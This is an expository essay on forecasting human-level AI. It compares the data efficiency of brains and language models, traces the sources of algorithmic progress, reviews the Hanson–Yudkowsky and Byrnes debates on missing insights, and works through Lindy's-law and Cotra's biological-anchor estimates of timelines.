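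Byrnes made a similar point in 2026 in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that defends current methods. Byrnes argued that no one can let a general learning algorithm explore virtual worlds, videos and books for the equivalent of 18 years, give it 30 hours of driving lessons and get a competent driver. If anyone could, they would have done so, because it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do. The essay's author agreed that a few ideas are missing, but saw about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. Such a system would be too large for the computers in today's cars, which may be partly why nobody has tried.

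### A child's words and a model's trillions

The most often cited difference between brains and current networks is how much data they need. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which adds up to fewer than 100 million by age 13. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words per waking hour, which gives about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even by Patel's higher count, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person gets by adulthood, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

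But models need some of that data because they learn about more subjects than any person does. A model that knows contract law, Finnish, organic chemistry and twenty programming languages would have to read more than a child even if it learned just as efficiently. It would be fairer to compare how much data a network and a child each need to learn what a child learns.

In the first round of the BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, researchers trained language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. More than half of the text came from speech, and about 40 percent was meant or suitable for children. The winning models used an improved transformer design called LTG-BERT. They did better than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the challenge's tests of grammar, understanding of short texts and generalisation. *BabyLM’s First Constructions* (2025)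 found that models from the 2024 round had learned many grammatical constructions, including some that look identical but work differently.

A general network can therefore learn a great deal of grammar from a child-sized amount of text. This is a real problem for the view that grammar requires a specialised inborn mechanism. It is weaker evidence about reasoning or common sense, which a short grammar test hardly measures. The networks also had an advantage over children, because the rules counted repeated text only once and a team could train its model on the same text many times. Children do replay some memories, but they don't hear every sentence of their childhood dozens of times.

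Many teams tried to copy another feature of childhood by giving their models easy material first, but according to Warstadt and colleagues this mostly didn't help. Adding pictures has been disappointing too, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes combining vision with language as still a significant challenge. It also reports a strong correlation between a model's score and the computation used to train it, even though every team had the same small amount of data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025) reports that this correlation was incomplete and that some entries beat the best earlier methods, so better designs were also contributing. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds Dutch and Chinese to the contest.

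Size might explain part of the gap. The brain has 100 trillion synapses or more, and Patel puts the largest models at around 5 trillion weights. Larger networks need less data to reach the same accuracy, and a standard equation for language models, from a 2022 Google DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, shows how much less. It gives the prediction error L for a network with N weights trained on D tokens:

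L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that no model can remove. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, the middle term is β/α times the last one. An infinitely large network would make the middle term disappear, so it could reach the same error with less data, by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel rounds it to ten and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

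The factor is larger for commercial models, which companies keep small relative to their training data because small models are cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) mentions that frontier models may exceed the balanced recipe by a factor of up to 100. For a model with 100 times the recipe's tokens per weight, the same equation gives a saving of about 200-fold, well above ten but far short of 50,000. Researchers fitted the equation to ordinary language models, so it may also be wrong for a network the size of a brain.

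*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* offers several other explanations. One is that people bring a lifetime of knowledge to anything new. In a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects. A network that starts with random weights lacks this knowledge even when the objects are undisguised. Machines can also get more out of each experience by learning a model of the world and then practising inside it. EfficientZero V2, which does this, scores higher than the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games after two hours of play, though it still does badly at games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time.

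Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count as well as real practice. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had learned the rules from 100 games and imagined the rest, Byrnes would still regard 40 million as the important number. People aren't taking in anything else while they play chess in their heads, and nobody has time to imagine millions of games. People probably don't make up the difference through their senses either. Vision supplies far more raw data than language does, but people who have been blind from birth, or even deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as others.

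On this evidence, the gap is smaller than the headline ratio, and part of it comes from comparing an experienced person with an inexperienced machine. The remaining gap is probably still large. That counts against the claim that today's networks already use the brain's principles, but it delays human-level AI only for work where data is scarce and practice is hard to simulate. If the essay is right, engineers can close much of the remaining gap by using more computation on each example, so closing it would depend on hardware as much as on design.

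### Learning on the job

People keep learning after their education ends. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed once developers release it, so whatever it learns from a user has to be stored outside the weights.

A model can keep what it learns in the text in front of it. After reading the manual for an unfamiliar program, it can often use the program correctly straight away. It can learn this way faster than a person, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. A model can also write notes and programs for itself to use later. The humanoid test used this method. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, and Artificial Analysis kept only the notes and code the model wrote. The model then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files.

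The November 2026 results show that models which keep only written records can do some physical tasks in places they have never seen. But the overall score doesn't separate what a model learned during practice from what it already knew. Written notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. A cook can write down that an oven runs hot, but not how dough feels when it is ready. None of the models learned to load a washing machine after five practice attempts with notes.

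The third possibility is to change the weights after release, which is closest to what synapses do. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. Their model wrote its own study material about a passage and then trained on it. This raised its score on questions about the passage, answered without seeing the text, from 33.5 to 47 percent. But as the model learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s, and brains largely avoid it.

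Learning from the results of one's own work is also slow for current models. When a developer trains a model by telling it only whether it succeeded, each attempt supplies at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≤ 1 bit

where p is the chance of success. A long task can take a model millions of tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that for the longest chains of reasoning the model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An apprentice who spoils a piece of work usually gets much more than one bit out of it, because they can see which step went wrong. Developers can supply some of this by scoring intermediate steps, but somebody then has to work out what a good step looks like.

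Whether this matters for human-level AI depends on the job. If thousands of people do the same tasks, a developer can train a model for them once and sell it to everyone. It is harder to train a model in advance for a job that depends on years of getting to know one company or patient. Notes may be enough for much of that work, since organisations already run largely on written records, but nobody has shown that they are enough in general.

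### Whether the leading systems are still simple

Building a system such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra takes much more than the few hundred lines of code in nanoGPT, so a supporter of the complex-machinery view could reasonably say that companies succeeded by abandoning simplicity.

The learning rule has stayed simple. Developers still use backpropagation, usually with Adam or a close variant. Adam is a 2014 method for setting the size of each adjustment. The architecture has become somewhat more complicated. Many models now divide each layer into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them, but the experts are alike before training and the layers still repeat.

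The training signals have changed far more. Developers now train models in large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, each with a task and a way to score the result. Patel describes job advertisements for people who will turn old documents into polished Word files, or write realistic securities filings, so that models can learn from them. Patel says each skill takes hundreds of human experts, and a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. He compares the resulting model to Frankenstein's monster, with "a billion grafts of carefully constructed examples sewn together".

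That looks a lot like the complex-machinery view, with companies doing the work of evolution one skill at a time. If a company used 10,000 environments, each with 50 kilobytes of instructions and scoring code, they would total 500 megabytes, twenty times what Kurzweil allowed for the brain's whole design.

But most of this is more like schooling than genes. Children also get exercises, corrections and exams that other people have prepared, and we don't count those as part of the brain's design. A person needs far fewer of them, though, which is the data gap again. Allen and Greaves expected progress in AI to depend on scientific discoveries, but writing another environment is ordinary work, such as hiring an expert to write securities filings, and thousands of people can do it at the same time.

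Language models are ahead of the designs that engineers made specially for robots, which is some evidence that models don't need each skill added separately. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of Astra's skill with robots carried over from other tasks and how much came from data about robots. AI companies also seem to spend much more on researchers and experiments than on buying experts' examples, which makes it doubtful that the examples account for most of the progress.

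The software around a model also affects its performance. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 30 points with a setup adapted to it and no change to its weights. In robot tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. In animals, the brainstem and spinal cord likewise handle much of the detail of movement. So the leading systems now have a few parts with different jobs. They resemble Marblestone's 2016 proposal, which combines one powerful learning rule with a great many training signals, more than Kurzweil's single repeated circuit.

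### A few large changes or many small ones

If progress had come from hundreds of separate improvements, each hard to find, the history of AI would support the complex-machinery view even though the code is short. Researchers measure an improvement by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs computation C and a new method matches its performance with C/f, the new method saves a factor of f.

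An earlier study estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this saving, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Moving from an LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before the transformer, to a modern transformer cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another.

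That leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. The answer seems to be that some savings grow with scale. If the old method's error falls as C⁻ᵃ and the new one's falls faster, as C⁻ᵇ, the saving is not a fixed number but grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs in this way, while the smaller changes made almost no difference to the rate. They then extended the two curves to the amount of computation that developers used in 2023:

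| Change | Saving at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between network size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold |
| The smaller changes together | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total and the transformer alone for 72 percent.

This is a long extrapolation, because the networks in the experiments had at most 29 million weights. A small error in either exponent would change the figure of 352 considerably, and a factor of 6.5 between this total and the earlier estimate is still unexplained. The result also depends on what counts as one change. The transformer of 2017 combined attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of a text, with shortcut connections between layers and a way of keeping signals at a steady size. Other researchers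 had published all three in the previous three years. The "one large change" was a successful combination of several ideas, though still far fewer than hundreds.

Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), relying partly on the same study. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself and the settings that make it work well, have probably reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He counts other progress separately, including ways to handle longer texts, better use of particular chips, better data, and new abilities such as reasoning that are hard to express as a saving in computation. Byrnes says he wrote the piece quickly and has no experience of training language models.

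He checked the idea against nanochat, a newer program by Karpathy, the author of nanoGPT. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a saving of roughly 600. Byrnes suggests it could break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He offers these numbers only as a plausible split, but other work supports the large share for data. Beren Millidge had made the same argument earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), pointing out that newer models are trained on vast amounts of mathematics, code and practice questions, while older ones were trained mostly on random web pages. Patel and Han tested the claim by training small models on every combination of seven designs and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better text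 saved a factor of 12 and better designs a factor of 3.7. The models were small and the multiple-choice tests fairly easy, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also think the main value of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

So the history up to 2023 is consistent with progress having come from a few important ideas, plus a great deal of data and computing. That history excludes reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. This too looks more like one large change than many small ones.

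This history weakens the idea that design and hardware are separate obstacles. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage is modest in a small network and enormous in a large one. A researcher who thought of it in 1995, when networks were small, would have seen little reason to prefer it and might well have dropped it. Some of the ideas that AI still needs could already be published but look unimpressive because no one has tried them in a large enough network.

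## One missing insight or many

A complicated brain delays human-level AI only if researchers still lack the ideas behind many of its parts. They already have some of those ideas, and more data or computing may make up for others. The delay therefore depends on how many necessary ideas are still missing and how long each takes to find.

### Ten insights or thousands

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the number of missing insights in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The posts fill most of a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Their main subject was whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought it could, because he believed intelligence depends mostly on architecture and architecture depends mostly on deep insights.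 In a live debate in 2011 he put the number at "about ten", and allowed that only one or two might be important.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in the early 1960s that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build better ones still. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

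Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what makes people so capable. Yudkowsky pointed out that other species had millions of years to accumulate useful tricks and still lost to humans, who had a better architecture. Hanson replied that if people with improved brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have everything civilisation has built up, which he called "content". He therefore had some hope for Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, whose developers say it now contains 25 million axioms. Yudkowsky thought Cyc hopeless, since a program can store the sentence "Bob works as an engineer" without knowing anything about Bob or engineers.

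*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, finds Hanson slightly ahead overall but Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc. Language models don't exactly match what either man expected. They need an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson expected, but a general network learns it from text, so nobody has to enter it fact by fact. This matters for forecasts because content a network can learn doesn't add to the number of ideas researchers must find.

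The review supports Hanson's view on the number of insights, citing a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support the opposite view, because two changes accounted for most of the savings in computation that they estimated up to 2023. Both can be true if most of the hundred improvements had very little effect. But Yudkowsky was badly wrong about hardware. He thought that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's, and that perhaps one from 1996 could too. The insights that mattered in the following years needed vastly larger machines.

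The mathematician Jack Schwartz had suggested a much larger number in the 1980s, when he said in a debate about AI that some of the developments under discussion might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Michael Nielsen quotes this with approval in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Nielsen thinks that AI depends on a great many simple, powerful ideas, and doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines. The basic code of a language model is already shorter than that, though the leading systems add a great deal to it.

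Hanson asked "how often such insights occur, and how many we would need," and he thought the record so far was discouraging. Nobody could answer either question in 2008, and later forecasters have mostly had to guess.

### A core that language models lack

Steven Byrnes makes a guess close to Yudkowsky's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered yet, and offers the human cortex as proof. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, running in about 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of these units do, but the theories contradict one another, and the simulations supporting some of them are toy models. With a correct and complete theory, somebody could write a program that does what the cortex does. Since nobody can, Byrnes concludes that at least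 one important idea about learning is missing.

The evidence for a single algorithm is fairly good for the sensory areas and weak for the frontal ones. In reply to doubters, Byrnes cites the small genome and the short evolutionary distance from apes to humans, and adds that humans later used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets. Those inventions are a good reason to think human ability is general, but a weaker reason to think the core is simple.

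Byrnes thinks language models lack the core and always will. In his view, developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and human work on one skill after another. His test for AGI is whether AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without any human help. Almost no individual could do that alone, but groups of people do it without another intelligent species keeping them on track.

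He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created among themselves without having learned a grammatical language from adults. He says a language model trained only on text without grammar would never produce grammar. That is probably true, but the children needed to understand one another, while the model would be rewarded only for predicting more ungrammatical text. The difference could come from the training signal rather than the learning rule.

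If Byrnes is right, the missing design needs very little hardware. He guesses that it could learn everything from scratch with a thousandth of the roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4. Ten H100 chips running at full speed could do that much computation, 2×10²² FLOP, in about 23 days. The same amount spread over the first twenty years of a person's life is about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s. That is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, so the guess isn't absurd, but it relies on one of the lowest plausible figures.

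Byrnes expects the final stage to be short too. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. Most of the work would come before that, while the approach still looked unimportant. He doesn't know how long that work will take, so he gives a range of 5 to 25 years. In favour of the low end, he notes that GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models in 2018. But although he firmly believes in a simple core, he doesn't think anyone can confidently rule out 2050, and he allows that it could take longer.

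*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a 2021 forum post by the pseudonymous writer lsusr, made a similar forecast. It predicted that the brain's core learning algorithm would fit in a handful of papers like Einstein's 1905 papers, which fill about 60 pages. Within ten years of the algorithm's publication, computers would run it at scale. Within another ten, a start-up could afford a version that surpassed the smartest person alive. Asked how likely all this was, lsusr answered "at least 10%".

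One reader gave a 75 percent chance that the brain's algorithm would fit in a handful of papers, but thought the chance of it running at scale within ten years of publication was far below 5 percent, because computers seemed much too weak. So people who agree that the algorithm is short can still disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive.

lsusr called the estimate of length a gut instinct in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021). The post adds that if the algorithm is too complicated for a handful of papers, nobody will build superintelligence by 2121. Donald Hobson rightly objected in the comments that evolution might have stumbled on a complicated algorithm even though simpler ones would work.

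### What the Riemann proof does to the analogy

If one simple idea could make AI far more powerful, somebody should have found it by now, given how much companies spend on the search. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook such valuable ideas for long, but he gives examples of ones they did overlook, including wheels on suitcases and the simple mathematical framework that Judea Pearl and others worked out after decades of confusion about cause and effect.

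Byrnes's most prominent example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a problem can stay unsolved just because it is hard, and that its solution may still look elegant once found. He imagined a critic saying that billions of dollars of investment would surely have produced a proof, and answered "Maybe! But not necessarily." Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis the following year.

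The proof supports Byrnes's main point. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for 167 years, but that didn't mean it was out of reach.

It is too early to tell whether the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is elegant in hindsight. The first version took about 17 million lines of code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that five days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable one of 300,000. Michael Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians is 265 pages long and still relies on the code for some steps. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive one of the bounds it needs. The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in less than a week, though not to a few pages. If learning algorithms are similar,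 the first design that works could be far bulkier than it needs to be, and people might build it before they understand it.

The Riemann proof seems to weaken another part of Byrnes's case. He expected language models to help find the missing core only in the way search engines and programming libraries do, not as researchers. But Claude contributed an idea that Alpöge considers crucial to the proof. Companies' spending on AI helped solve the problem, although they hadn't spent the money for that purpose. Forecasters who think AI still lacks a basic idea now have to consider that AI may help find it.

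Finding a new learning algorithm may be harder in one respect than proving a conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, and a computer can check every step. When a new learning rule fails, the idea may be wrong, or the network may just be too small. But finding an algorithm may also be easier, because any algorithm that learns well enough will do, while a proof has to establish one particular statement.

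### If the core has twenty parts

Readers of Byrnes's essay questioned whether a simple core would be quick to develop. One argued that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet getting to today's models still took years of research. Another objection was that the brain might combine something like 20 innovations (a number invented for the sake of argument), each hard to find. Evolution works by small improvements, so each innovation must have been useful to some animal before the next one appeared. AI that copied them one at a time should therefore improve gradually.

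Byrnes replied that nobody would be impressed until almost all the essential parts were in place. This is plausible now that language models exist, so gradual progress could go largely unnoticed. A system that learned as well as a mouse would be a great scientific achievement, but it couldn't write an email, and few customers would pay for it.

The arrival date of human-level AI depends more on how many of the brain's essential mechanisms AI still lacks than on how many there are. Byrnes thinks AI researchers already know about most of the useful parts outside the cortex, such as ways of learning from rewards and from prediction errors. If so, AI might lack only two or three mechanisms even if the brain has 20 essential ones.

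Language models might also reach human level before anyone finds the rest. Byrnes doesn't believe they will, but he wrote in 2025 that the answer would be clear "quite soon", and their progress has not slowed since. The first of these readers expected a middle course. Developers could combine an early, inefficient version of the new algorithm with a language model, and run it in a huge data centre long before anyone could run a finished version on a gaming computer. That seems more likely than someone suddenly succeeding in a basement, because companies already own the data centres and mix methods freely. Human-level AI would also arrive sooner this way, since researchers would need only enough new ideas to make up for what language models lack.

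### How long until the next breakthrough

Some people agree with Byrnes that AI needs a new paradigm (a basically different approach) and conclude that human-level AI must be a long way off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably go on for about as long as it already has.

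The rule follows from one assumption, which is that today is a random moment in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. Suppose that T years of the gap have passed, and call the fraction of it that is behind us f. Then f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the whole gap lasts T/f years. The next breakthrough arrives within t years if f is at least T/(t + T), so

chance of a breakthrough within t years = 1 − T/(t + T) = t / (t + T)

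The transformer appeared in 2017, so T, the number of years since the last breakthrough of that size, is 9. The chance of another is 25 percent within 3 years and 50 percent within 9. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives T = 16 for a breakthrough as important as deep learning, and a 25 percent chance of one within a little over 5 years. He points out that people who expect language models to reach human-level AI without a new paradigm give about the same dates.

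He also thinks a new paradigm would spread faster than the last one. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. lsusr had allowed up to ten years for the same stage.

Alexander's argument works well against anyone who thinks that "it needs a new paradigm" is enough to establish a late date. But the same formula also gives late dates a lot of weight. With T = 9, there is a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 81. With T = 16, the chance that the next breakthrough falls within Byrnes's 5 to 25 years is only 37 percent. Alexander thinks the true wait is probably shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast and AI will do more and more of the research itself.

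The answer also depends heavily on which breakthrough we count from. The latest on Alexander's list of landmarks is from 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. Counting from there, T is 2 and the chance of another breakthrough reaches 25 percent in eight months. Counting from the multi-layer networks of 1967, reaching 25 percent takes about 20 years. The formula also gives the chance of *some* breakthrough of a given size, which may not be the one that AI needs. The transformer was a very big breakthrough, but Byrnes doesn't think it supplied any of the missing core.

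### Waiting for twenty insights

Alexander's figures are for a single breakthrough. Suppose instead, as an illustration, that human-level AI needs 20 more independent insights, each of which takes nine years on average to find. If researchers find them one after another, finding them all takes an average of 20 × 9 = 180 years.

Now suppose that researchers look for all 20 from the start, and that each insight is equally likely to turn up in any year until somebody finds it. With 20 searches under way, the first success comes after 9/20 of a year on average, or about five months. The second takes another 9/19 of a year, and so on, until only one search is left and it takes nine years by itself. The total is

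9 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 32 years

The first ten insights arrive within about six years and the other ten take 26 more. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Insights still missing | Years if researchers find them one after another | Years if they look for all of them at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10, Yudkowsky's figure | 90 | 26 |
| 20 | 180 | 32 |
| 100, Schwartz's figure | 900 | 47 |

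If researchers can search for all the missing insights at once, needing 100 instead of 20 delays human-level AI by only 14 years. The delay is far longer if each insight depends on the one before. So someone who expects human-level AI to arrive late because the brain has many parts also needs a reason to think that researchers can't work on those parts in parallel.

Searching in parallel saves time only if there are enough researchers. Twenty searches at full speed need twenty times as many researchers as one. If a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among the problems, each search slows down in proportion and the total goes back to 180 years, even if everyone who finishes moves on to a problem that is still open.

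The 32 years also depend on every insight being about equally hard. Alexander's formula allows for some that are far harder than others, so much so that the average wait it implies is infinite. If each of the 20 insights separately followed that formula with T = 9, the chance of having all of them within t years would be

(t / (t + 9))²⁰

Even with all the searches running at once, the chance of having found all 20 insights doesn't reach 50 percent until about 255 years. One of the 20 would probably turn out to be extremely hard, as the Riemann hypothesis has been, and the other 19 wouldn't be enough without it. In the version with equal averages, the chance reaches 50 percent in about 30 years.

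Researchers may be able to avoid such a wait by working around an idea that is too hard to find. Each success could also make the next search faster, which the assumption of independence rules out. If AI tools cut the average search from nine years to three, the 180 years would become 60 and the 32 would become 11.

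## From assumptions about the brain to a date

Nobody knows how many ideas AI still lacks, so forecasters who want a specific year have usually worked from computation. The most influential attempt, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimated when a company could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" AI model. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the word in roughly Karnofsky's sense, for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took this to mean a world economy growing by about 30 percent a year instead of 3, and AI might cause that growth without reaching human level.

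A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation needed, based on a quantity in biology. Moravec and Kurzweil also started from the brain, but they estimated how powerful a computer must be to *run* a mind. Cotra instead uses the brain's FLOP/s to help estimate the computation needed to *train* one, as Open Philanthropy pointed out when it published Carlsmith's report.

### When did the brain's training begin?

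One answer is that it began at birth. Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the middle of Carlsmith's range, and assumed that a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is the lifetime anchor, and it fits the simple-network view. It leaves out everything evolution did, so it can be right only if researchers need little extra computation to supply whatever a baby starts with.

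Cotra thought the figure was far too low for the methods of 2020. GPT-3 had already read as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, language and solid objects that a network has to learn. Cotra therefore multiplied the anchor by about a thousand. AlphaStar's training took 10²³ FLOP and cost about a million dollars, so if slightly more computation were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have bought it. For this reason, Cotra gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which moved the median to 10²⁸.

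At the other extreme, training began with the first neurons. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds or so since neurons appeared, that comes to

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

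Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹, though some later summaries give 10⁴⁵. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.8×10⁴⁰ as a better upper bound, which is a small change on this scale.

The evolution anchor is right only if researchers' methods are no more efficient than natural selection, which is hard to believe. By the anchor's estimate, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution. If the anchor were right, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which Cotra describes as tiny and similar to jellyfish.

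### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra gave most weight to three neural network anchors, in which the brain determines only how big the model is. The model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times the brain's figure, because Cotra expected engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. A network of the 2020 kind running at that speed would have about 3×10¹⁴ weights, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is

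training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the FLOP per second of experience and P is the number of weights. K and α, which come from experiments with ordinary networks, determine how the number of training examples grows with the number of weights. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that runs a company.

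With a horizon of about nine hours, or 3.2×10⁴ seconds, and about 10¹⁴ examples, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 3.2×10⁴ × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3×10³⁴ FLOP

which is the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The short-horizon anchor covers everything up to 17 minutes, and the long-horizon one goes up to 32 years.

Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty. Evolution selected people for abilities that take years to pay off, such as learning a trade, so an AI might need years of experience for each example. But skills that models learn over short periods can carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had a horizon of only two minutes but beat people in matches of about 20 minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

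A calculation in Cotra's report shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction q of the training goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Neuroscientists have no way to measure q, so a forecaster who knew exactly how many FLOP/s the brain performs would still have to guess q.

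The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but replaces the 3×10¹⁴ weights with 7.5×10⁸, one for each byte of the human genome. Its premise is that evolution searched among short genomes rather than all possible large brains, and that researchers might do the same. With a horizon of about five years, the median is 3×10³³ FLOP. The anchor turns Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome into an estimate of training compute.

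Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network in which each adjustable number controls millions of operations. If they could, a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain should be able to learn to pick up new video games as quickly as people do, for

10¹¹ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5×10⁸ examples = 2.7×10²³ FLOP

or a little over $2 million. Nobody had trained one.

### Converting FLOP into years

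The formula that gave the delay from complicated neurons also gives the whole wait, if effective computation grows by the same factor every year:

years = log(needed ÷ available computation) ÷ log(yearly growth)

GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP. An AI that needed 10³⁵ would be twelve orders of magnitude away, a factor of a trillion. At 3.6 times a year the wait is 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years, and at 10.7 times a year it is 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 12. The same arithmetic for each of Cotra's anchors gives:

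| Anchor | Median FLOP needed | Cotra's weight | Years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 10% | 19 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 32 | 17 |

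The remaining 10 percent is for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough with the methods of 2020.

Someone who thinks that a short design learns nearly everything after birth should favour the top of the table, while someone who thinks that most of the brain's abilities came from evolution's long search should favour the bottom. Their estimates of the computation needed differ by a factor of ten trillion, but at the faster growth rate their dates differ by less than 13 years.

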